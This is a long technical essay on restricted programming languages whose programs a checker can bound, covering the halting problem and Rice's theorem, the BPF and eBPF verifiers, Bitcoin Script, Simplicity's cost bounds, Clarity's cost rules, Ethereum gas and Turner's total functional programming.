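# Restricted Languages That Make Every Program Checkable: eBPF, Smart Contracts, Total Functional Languages and Agent Plans

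## What a checker can decide, and what restricting a language buys

A restricted programming language leaves out features that most languages have, usually unlimited loops and recursion (functions that call themselves), so that a checker can settle some question about every program before it runs. A checker is a program that reads another program and accepts or rejects it. Linux has one for eBPF, a small instruction set in which users write programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several cryptocurrencies have restricted languages for smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Logicians write proofs in restricted languages. Some designers of AI agents now have the agent write its intended actions as a short plan in a restricted language, and a checker reviews the plan before the agent acts.

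In most of these cases, the people a program could harm don't know its author. Code inside a kernel can reach all of the machine's memory. An infinite loop there may freeze the machine, and a single write to the wrong address may corrupt another user's data. In a payment network, many computers run each contract to confirm the outcome, so one bad contract can harm all of them at once. Ethereum's founding paper, *A Next-Generation Smart Contract and Decentralized Application Platform* (2014), describes this risk for a network whose contracts may loop freely: a malicious user could submit an infinite loop and stall every computer that runs it. The natural precaution is to inspect each program before running it, but two theorems limit what inspection can determine.

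### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program eventually finishes on a given input, is undecidable. Perhaps the shortest published proof is in a letter to *The Computer Journal* by Strachey (1965).

Strachey supposes that someone has written a function T that takes any program R and returns "true" if R finishes and "false" if R runs forever. A program P could then compute T(P), go back to its own beginning if the result is "true", and stop if it is "false". P would run forever if T(P) were "true" and finish if T(P) were "false". T would be wrong about P in either case, so T cannot exist.

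P mentions itself, which may look like a trick. The usual textbook version, set out in Hamkins and Nenu's *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), avoids this. A program q takes the text of any program p as input and does the opposite of what p would do if given its own text. Running q on q then gives the contradiction. Hamkins and Nenu also point out that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks credit with the result, never discusses halting, and that its machines run forever by design. Turing did prove that no algorithm decides whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is mathematically equivalent. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem".

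The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but the answer is still obvious for many individual programs, such as one that counts from one to ten and stops.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that halting is not the only undecidable question about programs. If a property depends only on what programs compute, not on how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide which programs have it. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever sends the user's password over the network. Given any program A, we could build a new program that runs A in a sealed simulation and sends the password once A has finished. The new program leaks the password exactly when A finishes, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. matklad (2024),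 in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, gives the same construction in general form and notes that a checker can easily decide properties of the text, such as whether a program is shorter than four kilobytes.

The designer of a restricted language looks for a rule about a program's text that guarantees something about its behaviour. One such rule is that no instruction jumps backwards. A checker can test this in one pass, and a program that obeys the rule must finish, provided it has no other way to repeat instructions.

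### Three responses and four verdicts

Designers have responded to the two theorems in three ways. The first is to restrict the language until the question becomes easy, usually by removing unbounded loops. Increment's *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* defines these as any repetition where the number of rounds is unknown when the loop begins, which is broad enough to include recursion. The second is to approximate. The checker accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Karellen (2019), in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, argues that refusing some useful programs is unfortunate but does not make checkers impossible or useless. The third is to stop the program at run time once it has used up a budget, without predicting its behavior.

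A checker's verdict can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is safe** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Program is unsafe** | False acceptance: the checker is unsound | Correct rejection |

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property it checks. A false rejection occurs when the checker refuses a safe program because it could not prove the program safe. A false acceptance in a kernel can give an attacker control of the machine, while a false rejection means an afternoon of rewriting for a programmer. Designers who care about security therefore aim for soundness and tolerate false rejections. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. The engineering effort goes into accepting more safe programs without accepting any unsafe ones.

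Some false rejections are unavoidable if the language is Turing complete, meaning that it can express every computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. A checker that always answered and never wrongly accepted or rejected a program would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out for the properties it covers. In the same discussion as Karellen, a commenter named excors pointed out that the set of all eBPF programs anyone could write may be Turing complete, but the set the checker accepts cannot be if it accepts only programs it can prove will halt.

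Run-time limits avoid both theorems because they don't require predicting what a program will do. The simplest form, as matklad describes it, is an interpreter that counts steps and quits with an error after a billion. Ethereum uses gas, a budget that each step of a contract uses up. When the gas runs out, the network stops the contract and reverses its changes, so nobody can use a half-finished withdrawal to take money without lowering the balance. Ethereum's paper also considers a contract that settles a bet by taking the median of nine data feeds. An attacker who controls one feed could replace it with an infinite loop, so that every attempt to collect the money runs out of gas. The contract can prevent this by setting its own gas limit on the call to each feed. These limits protect only against programs that run too long, and a contract can pay the wrong person in a few steps without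 reaching its limit.

Most working systems combine the responses. eBPF has a small instruction set, a checker that approximates, and a limit on the checker's own work. In the discussion with Karellen, another commenter, johill, quoted the relevant kernel code, which makes the checker stop and reject a program after processing one million instructions. This limit ensures that the checker itself halts.

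### Always stopping and always having an answer

Advocates of restricted languages sometimes call them "decidable", which conflates the claim that every program in the language stops with the claim that an algorithm can answer every question about every program in it. The first claim does not imply the second, even for a language with no loops.

Some programs only read a few integers of any size, combine them by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and output the result. Each program evaluates a polynomial. It has no loops, so it always stops, after a number of operations we can count in advance. We might want to know whether any inputs make the output zero, for example if the next program divides by it.

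For the program that computes x² − 2y² − 7, a short search finds a zero at x = 3 and y = 1. If the 7 is replaced by a 3, no search will succeed, because x² − 2y² can never equal 3. If it did, x would have to be odd, and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. Since 2y² leaves remainder 0 or 2, the difference leaves remainder 1 or 7, never 3. Other polynomials need quite different arguments, and mathematicians have tried for decades to settle some of them without success.

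In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers, the tenth in his famous list of problems. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Hamkins and Nenu quote the physicist Roger Penrose on the central idea, which is to encode the action of any Turing machine in a polynomial equation. The equation has a solution in integers exactly when the machine halts, so a procedure for Hilbert's problem would also solve the halting problem. Each run of the polynomial program is finite, but the question concerns infinitely many runs, so the search is again unbounded.

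Rice had already noted in the last paragraph of his 1953 paper that the situation stays the same if one considers only functions that always give a result. Questions about the full set of a function's outputs remain undecidable even if one allows only primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a programmer can write with loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins.

Real processors work with words of fixed length, commonly 64 bits, which makes the question decidable in principle. A program with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a checker could try them all. At a billion pairs a second, this would take about 10²² years. Faster methods exist and often succeed, but multiplication and subtraction on words can encode any Boolean formula, and no known method for checking such formulas avoids exponential time in the worst case.

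The answer can change too, because word arithmetic wraps round, dropping the leading digits of any result too large for the word. Over the ordinary integers, x² + 7 is never less than 7. In an 8-bit word, which can hold 256 values, x = 75 gives 5,632, which is 22 × 256, so the stored result is zero. For every longer word length, including 64 bits, some x also gives zero. A checker that used ordinary integer arithmetic would be unsound because it would accept a division by x² + 7 as safe.

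"Decidable" is therefore informative only alongside the question being decided, the kind of arithmetic involved and a rough idea of how much computation is needed. Even when all the programs are finite and an exact answer exists, a checker may approximate because finding that answer may take too much computation.

### Three families of restricted language

The Linux checker for eBPF, called the verifier, has to establish that a program finishes, touches only permitted memory, and passes suitable arguments to helpers, the trusted kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. To check memory accesses, it tracks the range each value must lie in and which of the value's bits are certain. These checks benefit the machine's owner and everyone who shares the machine. The program's author has to give up open-ended loops and sometimes rearrange safe code until the verifier accepts it.

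Contract languages without unbounded loops protect both the operators of the computers that have to run every contract and the people whose money a contract holds. Bitcoin Script, in which users of Bitcoin state the conditions for spending a coin, has no loops, and two later languages, Simplicity and Clarity, also exclude open-ended repetition. Every contract in these languages finishes, and a tool can put an upper bound on the resources it will use before anyone runs it. Programmers mainly lose brevity. Ethereum's paper notes that they can imitate a loop in Bitcoin Script by writing out its body many times.

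Total functional languages come from logic. A language is total if every program it accepts finishes on every input, and a functional language builds programs out of mathematical functions, without commands that alter memory. The checker examines types and, in many of these languages, also verifies that each recursive call receives a smaller part of the original input. The main beneficiary is the reader of a proof. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) explains that a type can be read as a proposition and a program of that type as its proof. Unrestricted recursion would allow a version of Russell's paradox, and with it a "proof" of any proposition. Programmers therefore lose every form of recursion that the checker cannot verify is shrinking, and the language is no longer Turing complete.

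### Whether the missing power matters

*Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete* (2020) argues that a serious language does not need *Turing completeness*, despite its reputation as essential. According to the paper, a language without it is in principle enough to solve any algorithmic problem that application programmers meet, and designers have allowed unlimited loops and recursion out of expediency. The paper argues that, as a result, automatic tools can do much less to find bugs and make software safe.

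A total language cannot express its own interpreter, which Turner names as the standard example of what such a language cannot express. To see why, suppose h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on are all the programs in the language that take one number and return one number, and let f(n) be the result of running h(n) on the input n, plus one. Then f always finishes, because every h(n) does, but it is not in the list, because it differs from each h(n) at the input n. An interpreter written in the language would make f easy to write there too, so no such interpreter can exist. Turner also warns against concluding that total languages are weak. Kurt Gödel showed in 1958 that even a very simple one, with numbers and primitive recursion, can express every function whose termination is provable in ordinary first-order arithmetic.

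matklad proves a more down-to-earth version. The whole state of a Turing machine at one moment fits into three numbers: one for its internal state and two for the parts of its tape on either side of the reading head. A single step of the machine is then a little arithmetic with some conditions. A loop with a fixed count can repeat that step N times, for any N that the program has calculated beforehand. If the original algorithm needs at most N steps, the loop gives the same result. It is enough to choose an absurdly generous N, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n, and practically every algorithm in use fits.

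The claim that application programmers could manage without Turing completeness is therefore correct, but the same proof shows that the restriction achieves little on its own. With n = 10, the generous bound is a 309-digit number of steps. A program that took that many steps would satisfy any termination checker, but matklad concludes that in practice a program that ends after a billion years is no different from one that never ends. *Turing Incomplete Languages* (Mitchell, 2020) makes the same point with a function that doubles the length of a list. Ten successive calls turn one element into 1,024. Another 263 calls produce a list with at least one element for every atom in the universe, from a program that fits on a page. Passing a termination check doesn't ensure that a program will finish soon enough for a user at a keyboard or a kernel that has to handle the next network packet.

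Mitchell had worked on three languages whose designers banned recursion but restored it after finding that the ban turned simple tasks into puzzles. The workarounds could also be slow. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes time proportional to n log n on average for a list of n items. If the programmer has to imitate its open-ended loop by first building a list of n² elements to count through, every run takes time and memory proportional to n².

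The appeal to Rice's theorem in *Programming languages shouldn't and needn't be Turing complete* is also weaker than it looks, because the last paragraph of Rice's paper shows that undecidability remains even among functions that always finish. A restriction helps with automatic analysis when the designer has chosen it for a particular analysis, but knowing only that programs stop helps rather little. Haskell for All's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020) concedes nearly all of this, although it was written by the creator of Dhall, a total language for configuration files. It includes code for a function that grows fast enough to keep the interpreter busy for longer than the age of the universe. The post defends totality indirectly. To guarantee it, Dhall had to exclude general recursion, escape hatches in the type system, and arbitrary side effects such as writing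 files, and people who worry about security want those exclusions anyway.

matklad sees only two workable ways to guarantee a limit on running time. Either the processing is so simple that its running time is visibly proportional to the size of the input, or the system meters execution and stops it at a limit. Mitchell exempts languages designed for proof or analysis from the general scepticism, such as Idris, in which programmers write proofs alongside programs, and Hume, which limits what programs can express so that tools can analyse their use of resources. The three families above also qualify for this exemption, because in each somebody relies on the result of the check. A Bitcoin node operator can decide whether to run a script after learning the maximum number of operations it can perform, but learns very little from knowing only that it will end.

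## Leaving out loops and recursion: Bitcoin Script, Simplicity and Clarity

The easiest maximum to compute is the length of the program itself. *The BSD Packet Filter* (McCanne and Jacobson, 1993) described a system with this property for BSD, Berkeley's version of Unix. eBPF, originally "extended BPF", is named after it. Network administrators wanted to watch selected traffic, such as every packet sent to one machine, but copying all packets out of the kernel was slow. Their system let a monitoring program give the kernel a small filter. The kernel ran the filter on each arriving packet and copied out only the packets the filter accepted.

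### Jumps that only go forward

A filter runs on an imaginary processor with two registers and a little scratch memory. One of McCanne and Jacobson's examples uses eleven instructions to accept packets that use TCP, a common transport protocol, and have a chosen port number. The first two instructions load the packet's type and, if it is not IP, jump to the last instruction, which rejects the packet. The next ones check that the packet carries TCP and is not a later fragment of a larger packet, find where the TCP header begins, and compare the port. The filter rejects a packet of the wrong type after three steps and never takes more than ten.

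The kernel must validate a filter before installing it. The validator in FreeBSD's *bpf_filter.c*, which descends from a Berkeley file of June 1993, is a few dozen lines long and reads the filter once from top to bottom. It checks that every instruction exists, that scratch memory addresses are in range, that no instruction divides by a constant zero, and that the last instruction returns a result. It also checks that every jump lands inside the program. Jump distances are unsigned numbers counted from the next instruction, so a jump that lands inside the program can only go forward.

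Each step moves to a later instruction, so no instruction can run twice, and a filter of n instructions takes at most n steps. The filter cannot run past the end because its last instruction is a return.

Even this design leaves some checks until run time. Future packet lengths are unknown when the filter is validated, so the kernel must check loads of packet data as the filter runs, according to a comment in Apple's *bpf_filter.c*. If a load goes past the end of the packet, or the filter divides by a register that holds zero, the kernel stops the filter and rejects the packet.

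### Bitcoin Script

*Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) describes Bitcoin Script as a sequence of operations on a stack, with conditionals but no loops. The sender of a coin locks it with a script, and whoever wants to spend it supplies the input. Every computer in the network then runs the script on that input. The payment is valid if the script finishes without an error and leaves a nonzero value on top of the stack.

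A limit on the number of steps protects the network only if each step takes little time and memory. Checking a digital signature takes the most time of any operation in Bitcoin Script, so Bitcoin nodes count the signature checks in a script before running it and reject the script if there are too many. Operations that enlarge data are another danger. If a script duplicates the top item on the stack and joins the two copies, the item doubles in length. Repeating this forty times takes only eighty operations and turns a single byte into 2⁴⁰ bytes, about a terabyte.

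In 2010, Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled the joining operation, multiplication and many other operations. That year Nakamoto also capped a script at 10,000 bytes, a stack item at 520 bytes, and the number of operations other than simple pushes at 201. These limits work, but they leave little to program with. O'Connor observes that nearly all scripts in use follow a few templates for checking signatures.

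### Simplicity's types and combinators

O'Connor, who works at the Bitcoin company Blockstream, designed Simplicity to express far more than Bitcoin Script while still letting anyone compute a limit on the computing resources a program will use before it runs. Its types come in three forms. The unit type, written 1, has a single value. A sum type A + B holds either a value of A or a value of B, with a tag that records which. A product type A × B holds one value of each.

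A bit is the sum 1 + 1, in which only the tag carries information. A pair of bits is a product, a pair of those products is a four-bit word, and further doubling gives words of 32 or 256 bits. No type can contain itself, so Simplicity has no lists of unlimited length. Every type has a finite number of values, which you can count by reading the type as arithmetic. For example, (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) has four values.

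Each program is a function from one type to another. Programmers build it from nine combinators, which are small functions or ways of joining functions together.

| Combinator | Effect on the input |
|---|---|
| iden | returns the input unchanged |
| unit | ignores the input and returns the single value of type 1 |
| comp s t | runs s, then runs t on the result |
| injl t, injr t | runs t and puts a left or right tag on the result |
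| case s t | takes a pair, reads the tag on its first half, and runs s for left or t for right |
| pair s t | runs s and t on the same input and pairs the results |
| take t, drop t | runs t on the first or second half of a pair |

The function that flips a bit, called "not", is `comp (pair iden unit) (case (injr unit) (injl unit))`. Its first part puts the bit into a pair, because `case` takes a pair as input. A left tag stands for 0 and a right tag for 1. If the bit is 0, `case` runs `injr unit`, which produces a right tag, 1. If the bit is 1, it runs `injl unit`, which produces a left tag, 0.

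No combinator can refer to the expression that contains it, so evaluation moves down a finite tree and stops at the leaves, which are always "iden" or "unit".

O'Connor proved that these nine combinators can express every function between Simplicity types. The proof uses a lookup table with one entry for each possible input, which is impractical. SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin relies on, repeatedly applies a step that turns 768 bits into 256, and a table for that step would need 2⁷⁷⁶ bits. O'Connor instead wrote the step as a structured expression of 3,274,442 combinators. Many parts of that expression are identical, so storing each distinct part once reduces it to 1,130 nodes.

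### Computing a bound from the program text

Counting a program's resources requires a specific machine model, so O'Connor defined one called the Bit Machine. It keeps one stack of frames for reading and another for writing. A frame is a row of cells, each either empty or holding a 0 or 1. Ten instructions create and discard frames, copy cells and move the reading and writing positions. The machine crashes if it reads an empty cell or writes to a full one. O'Connor proved in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that correctly translated Simplicity programs never crash it.

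The number of cells a value occupies depends only on its type:

- size(1) = 0
- size(A + B) = 1 + max(size(A), size(B))
- size(A × B) = size(A) + size(B)

The unit type needs no cells because it has only one value. A sum needs one cell for the tag and enough cells for the larger alternative. A bit therefore takes 1 + max(0, 0) = 1 cell, and a type that holds either a two-bit word or a single bit takes 1 + max(2, 1) = 3.

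The memory bound for a whole program starts with the size of its input plus the size of its output. To this the checker adds working space, which it computes from the leaves of the expression upwards. A leaf needs none. The combinators with one part need whatever that part needs. "Case" and "pair" need the larger of their two parts' requirements, since "case" runs only one part and "pair" can reuse the space after the first part finishes. Only composition adds anything, because the machine has to store the intermediate result:

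extra(comp s t) = size(B) + max(extra(s), extra(t)), where B is the type of the value passed from s to t.

For "not", the intermediate value is a bit paired with a unit, which occupies one cell. The working space is therefore one cell, and the input and output take one cell each, for a total of three. O'Connor also proved in Coq that no run exceeds the bound computed this way.

The time bound follows the same pattern, with sums in place of some of the maxima. For composition, it is the time for s plus the time for t plus three instructions to create the intermediate frame, make it available for reading and discard it. For "pair", it is the sum of the times of the parts, and for "case", it is the time of the slower branch plus a small overhead.

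### A tiny program with a trillion steps

The difference between sums and maxima has a large effect once a program reuses its own parts. Let f₀ be "not", let f₁ be comp f₀ f₀, let f₂ be comp f₁ f₁, and so on up to f₄₀. Each definition doubles the number of times "not" runs, so f₄₀ applies it 2⁴⁰ times, or about 1.1 trillion. It returns the original bit because 2⁴⁰ is even.

If each shared part is stored only once, f₄₀ has 48 nodes, eight for "not" and one for each of the 40 doublings. Written out in full, it would have about 11 trillion. Its memory bound is 43 cells, because each composition adds just one cell for the intermediate bit. Its time bound slightly more than doubles at each level and passes a trillion instructions. At a billion applications of "not" a second, the program would run for 18 minutes on every computer that had to check the payment. Forty more doublings would add 40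 nodes and raise the running time to about 38 million years.

The program is certain to stop, but only a bound on its running time protects the network, and the checker can find that bound almost at once. It computes the bound for each shared node once and reuses the answer, so the analysis of f₄₀ takes 48 small calculations. O'Connor points out that analysis time grows with the shared graph, while running time can grow with the full tree. The checker must also handle overflow, because after about 64 doublings the bound no longer fits in a 64-bit word. If the counter wrapped round to a small number, the checker would accept the program.

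On a live network, the bound also affects the transaction fee. The Simplicity documentation defines "cost" as a measure of processor use, while memory has a fixed cap. The network converts the cost into a minimum weight, which is Bitcoin's adjusted measure of a transaction's size, and the spender pays fees on that weight. A program that needs much computation but few bytes may have to carry padding to reach its minimum weight. The project's documents put the ceiling for one program at about one million or about four million weight units, depending on the document. Bitcoin allots 50 units to a signature check, so even the higher ceiling allows only about 80,000 checks, which a modern processor can do in one or two seconds.

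Running SHA-256 one bit at a time would be far too slow for real payments. O'Connor solves this with "jets", an idea from an earlier system called Urbit. When the interpreter recognises a common expression, such as 32-bit addition or the SHA-256 step, it runs fast native code that gives the same result. Proofs about a program can ignore jets, since each is supposed to be equivalent to the expression it replaces. But the native code becomes part of the trusted base, all the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and its resource use has to be measured.

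### Clarity

Clarity is the contract language of Stacks, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin. It looks much more like an ordinary programming language than Simplicity does, and contracts can keep data from one call to the next. Stacks' *SIP 002 Smart Contract Language* forbids recursion and allows repetition only through three operations on lists: "map" applies a function to every item, "filter" keeps the items that pass a test, and "fold" combines all the items into one value. The programmer must declare a maximum length for each list. Contracts can also store tables of unlimited size, but they cannot loop over them.

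The ban on recursion also covers indirect recursion, in which one function calls a second and the second calls the first, because the pair could run forever. When someone publishes a contract, nodes check its function calls for cycles and accept it only if there are none (an acyclic call graph). This guarantees that the contract will finish but, as with Simplicity, not that it will finish quickly. Someone could put forty short functions on top of a simple one, each calling the function below it twice, and a single call to the top function would run the bottom one 2⁴⁰ times.

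Clarity developers publish their source code, and the nodes interpret it without compiling it, so readers can inspect exactly what will run. Most Ethereum developers write in Solidity and publish compiled code, so the compiler must also be correct. O'Connor likewise expected compilers to produce Simplicity code from more convenient languages.

*Clarity Execution Cost Assessment* (Blankstein and Rosenbluth, 2019) sets out Clarity's official cost rules. The rules cover five quantities: processor time, the number of reads from stored data, the number of writes, the total length of the reads, and the total length of the writes. Each block, which is a batch of transactions, has a limit for every quantity. If a block exceeds any limit, the network rejects the whole block, and the miner who assembled it loses the reward.

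Blankstein and Rosenbluth describe two ways to measure the resources a contract uses. A node can add them up while the contract runs, or a tool can compute a worst case from the source. The tool assumes that every list has its maximum length and, at each branch, takes the maximum of each resource separately. If one branch makes one write and takes one unit of time, and the other makes no writes and takes two units, the tool counts one write and two units, a combination that no run would use.

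For a fold, the processor cost is

a + lookup + L × apply,

where a is a fixed charge, "lookup" is the cost of finding the function, L is the length of the list, and "apply" is the cost of running the function on one item. *More Accurate Cost Functions for Clarity Native Functions* (2021), a proposal on the Stacks forum, gives constants that make a calculation possible. It sets the fixed charge at 489, the lookup at 26, and an addition of x numbers at 11x + 152, which is 174 for two numbers. A fold that adds up a list of at most 100 numbers therefore costs at most

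489 + 26 + 100 × 174 = 17,915 units.

Reading the list out of a variable adds roughly 3,200. If the list holds three numbers, the fold itself uses only 1,037, so the worst case is about 17 times too high for that run.

The unit has no physical meaning until someone calibrates it. The forum proposal aimed to make a full block of 5 billion units take under 30 seconds, which puts one unit at six nanoseconds and this fold at about a tenth of a millisecond. The Stacks developers had deliberately launched with pessimistic constants, under which the same fold would have counted as 302,000 units. Constants that are too high waste space in the block, and constants that are too low let a block take longer to check than its limit suggests. Developers have to measure these constants because they can't be derived from the structure of the language.

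### How much Clarity computes in advance

According to Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability*, a Clarity call cannot run out of gas partway through, because static analysis can accurately estimate its cost before execution. The language does make such an analysis possible, but the network relies on a meter that runs during execution. The 2021 proposal describes a dynamic cost tracker inside the interpreter. A reply on the same page explains that the charge for a fold does not include the length of the list because the tracker charges for the function each time it runs.

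The claim is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the caller does not set a gas allowance that could prove too small. A call's metered resource use still counts towards the block's limits, and a miner cannot include a call that would exceed them. Callers also could not always look up the maximum resources a call might use. Stacks developers regarded a complete static analyser as a large research task, and proposed estimating a call's resource use from records of earlier calls.

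By 2026, the Clarinet toolkit for Clarity developers included a static tool, but programmers were still correcting it. *Fix* (brady-stacks, 2026), submitted in March, addressed a case involving a function that accepts up to 64 numbers. When another function called it with a list of one, the tool still based its result on all 64. That result was a valid upper bound, but a very loose one for setting a fee.

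The Algorand blockchain originally limited the total computation assigned to a program's instructions, which it added up before the program ran. Version 4 of its contract language introduced loops and replaced this static check with tracking at run time.

### What gas guarantees instead

Ethereum relies only on a gas meter and lets contracts loop freely. Das and Qadeer explain in *Exact and Linear Time Gas Cost Analysis* that every operation has a fixed gas price and the caller sets a gas limit for the transaction. If the limit is too low, the transaction fails, and the caller loses all of the gas and has to try again with a higher limit. If the limit is too high, the network returns the surplus, so the network has to measure gas use as the contract runs, even when the caller has computed an upper bound.

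This gives the network a strong guarantee without any analysis. No transaction can use more computation than its limit allows, and the miner gets paid even when the transaction fails. The caller gets a weaker guarantee. O'Connor notes that the result and gas cost of an Ethereum contract can depend on the data stored when a miner includes the transaction. A caller may test a transaction successfully and still see it fail a minute later because somebody else's transaction went first.

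Stacks' documentation cites a contract called GovernMental as an extreme case. Before making a payout, it had to delete its table of records, which had grown so large that deleting it needed more gas than a block allowed. A programmer could not have written a loop to delete the table in Clarity, because Clarity contracts cannot iterate over tables. They would have had to use a list with a declared maximum length or let each user handle their own entry.

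Simplicity gives callers the strongest guarantee of the three. A program can read only the transaction that spends the coin, so the spender can run it beforehand and get the same result as the network. The network can reject a program whose cost bound is too high without running it. But the spender pays for the bound even if the actual run uses less computation. O'Connor's design lets the spender replace unused branches with a short hash, which removes their cost and keeps them private. Clarity falls between the other two. The source text fixes its worst-case cost, but the outcome and actual cost of a call can depend on stored data, as they do on Ethereum.

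### How often contracts use loops

Whether these restrictions would inconvenience many programmers depends partly on how often contracts use loops or recursion. Researchers at the Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences in Germany downloaded 53,575 Ethereum contracts and recorded which forms of repetition each one used. HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non-Turing Complete* reports that 35.3% of the contracts, or about 18,900, fell into categories involving loops or recursion. For-loops accounted for 24.8%, recursion for 3.6%, and a further category for 6.9%.

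HackerNoon takes the total as evidence that contracts do need a Turing-complete language, whereas the researchers concluded that most do not. The researchers' conclusion is better supported, because nearly two thirds of the contracts had no repetition to restrict, and many for-loops go through a list whose maximum length the programmer could have declared, as Clarity's fold requires. The figures are little help in judging how hard it would be to rewrite the rest, and they give equal weight to a contract that holds a large sum and one that nobody has ever used.

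### Use in 2026

Simplicity has run since July 2025 on Liquid, a separate network for Bitcoin-based assets (Blockstream, *Simplicity Launches on Liquid Mainnet*, 2025). In March 2026 Blockstream's researchers used it there to demonstrate transaction signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Simplicity does not run on Bitcoin itself. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, that would require a soft fork, a change to the rules that the network has to adopt.

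Most programmers would write Simplicity contracts in SimplicityHL, a language with a more familiar syntax that compiles to Simplicity. Its lists have a declared bound, as in Clarity, but the bound must be a power of two. In August 2026 the developers' page for SimplicityHL still described it as unfinished and not ready for production use.

Clarity has been in use since Stacks 2.0 launched in 2021, and its recent changes have mostly been repairs. *Clarity 5 (and epoch 3.4)*, a proposal from early 2026, corrects known faults in the interpreter without altering the language's intended behaviour. One fault caused a run-time error in the cost calculation when a contract passed an empty buffer to a certain built-in function.

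## Total functional languages: recursion that must shrink

Clarity programmers must declare a maximum length for every list. Total functional languages need no declared maximum, because the size of the input limits how many times a function can repeat. A function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, so a list of five items allows at most five further calls.

In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed this discipline partly as a better way to teach programming. Functional programmers define functions by equations and like to reason about those equations as in school algebra, replacing one side with the other. Turner objected that this reasoning is not quite valid in ordinary functional languages such as Haskell or Turner's own Miranda.

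### How one equation breaks algebra

Most functional languages accept this definition of a function on whole numbers:

`loop n = 1 + loop n`

Putting 0 for n gives loop 0 = 1 + loop 0. Subtracting loop 0 from both sides leaves 0 = 1.

The subtraction is the faulty step, because the rule e − e = 0 holds only for numbers. The computation of loop 0 never finishes, so loop 0 is not a number. Theorists deal with this by adding a value to every type, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), which stands for a computation that crashes or runs forever. Turner points out that many familiar laws then need exceptions, and that proof by induction has to cover ⊥ as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on.

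The extra value ⊥ also complicates language design. Logical "and" has one meaning if both inputs must be true or false, but four possible versions if an input may be ⊥, depending on which inputs the function evaluates before it returns. A total language has no ⊥, so it has only one version of "and", and a compiler can evaluate expressions in any order because every order terminates with the same result.

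### Turner's rules

Every operation must return a value for every input, so Turner accepts 0 / 0 = 0. Taking the first item of a list is harder, because an empty list has no first item and no sensible default suits every type. The function can take an extra argument to return when the list is empty, or the programmer can write out the empty and non-empty cases wherever the program needs a first item.

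Another rule limits how types may refer to themselves. A list type may do so, since a list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. Turner forbids types whose values contain functions that take the same type as input. *Total functional programming*, a blog post about Turner's later work, gives an example of what goes wrong. Suppose a value of type Silly wraps a function that takes a Silly, and define

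`bad (Silly f) = f (Silly f)`

Evaluating `bad (Silly bad)` unwraps the function `bad` and applies it to `Silly bad`, which gives `bad (Silly bad)` again. The evaluation never ends, although no function mentions itself in its own definition.

Each recursive call must receive a syntactic part of the function's input. A compiler can check this rule, called structural recursion, by looking at the program's text.

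These rules seem to exclude any program that is meant to keep running. Turner treats an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and neither stream has a last item. Turner, in *Total Functional Programming* (2004), as well as in the 1995 paper, therefore separates two kinds of type. Data is always finite. Codata may be infinite, and a function that produces it must put out a piece of the result before it calls itself again. The Fibonacci numbers come from

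`f a b = a <> f b (a + b)`

starting with f 0 1, where `<>` puts an item at the front of a possibly infinite list. Each call yields one number, so a program that wants ten numbers gets them after ten steps. Without the `a <>` the function would call itself forever and yield nothing, and the compiler would reject it. The compiler also rejects a function that tries to count the items of such a list, because the list may have no end.

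Satisfying the codata rule can require substantial mathematics. The sieve of Eratosthenes produces the primes by discarding multiples of the primes already found. Between one prime and the next it discards numbers without producing anything, and the compiler cannot verify that another prime will ever come. Turner notes that the programmer has to build in a bound on the distance to the next prime. Such a bound exists because there is always a prime between n and 2n when n is greater than 1, but this is a theorem of number theory and is not evident from the program.

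### A function the checker accepts and one it rejects

The length of a list takes two equations:

`length [] = 0`
`length (x : xs) = 1 + length xs`

The pattern `x : xs` stands for a list whose first item is `x` and whose remaining items are `xs`. The recursive call receives `xs`, which is part of the pattern on the left, so the checker accepts the function without any calculation or help from the programmer.

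Division by repeated subtraction is less straightforward:

`div m n = if m < n then 0 else 1 + div (m − n) n`

To divide 7 by 2, the function calls itself on 5, 3 and 1 and returns 3. The checker rejects it because m − n is calculated, not a part of m exposed by pattern matching. The rejection is correct, since the function never finishes when n is 0. Adding the equation `div m 0 = 0` fixes this. The function then finishes on every input, but the checker still rejects it, this time incorrectly.

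One remedy is to add an argument that does nothing except count down:

`divide 0 m n = 0`
`divide (k + 1) m n = if m < n then 0 else 1 + divide k (m − n) n`

The programmer then defines div m n as divide (m + 1) m n, keeping the separate equation for n = 0. The checker verifies that k is a part of k + 1 and does not examine the other arguments. A starting value of m + 1 is enough because every round subtracts at least 1 from m. Turner calls this a "sledge-hammer", and it works for any algorithm whose number of steps the programmer can bound in advance. But the checker does not test whether the bound is large enough. If the programmer started the count at 2, the checker would still accept the function, but dividing 7 by 2 would give 2 instead of 3.

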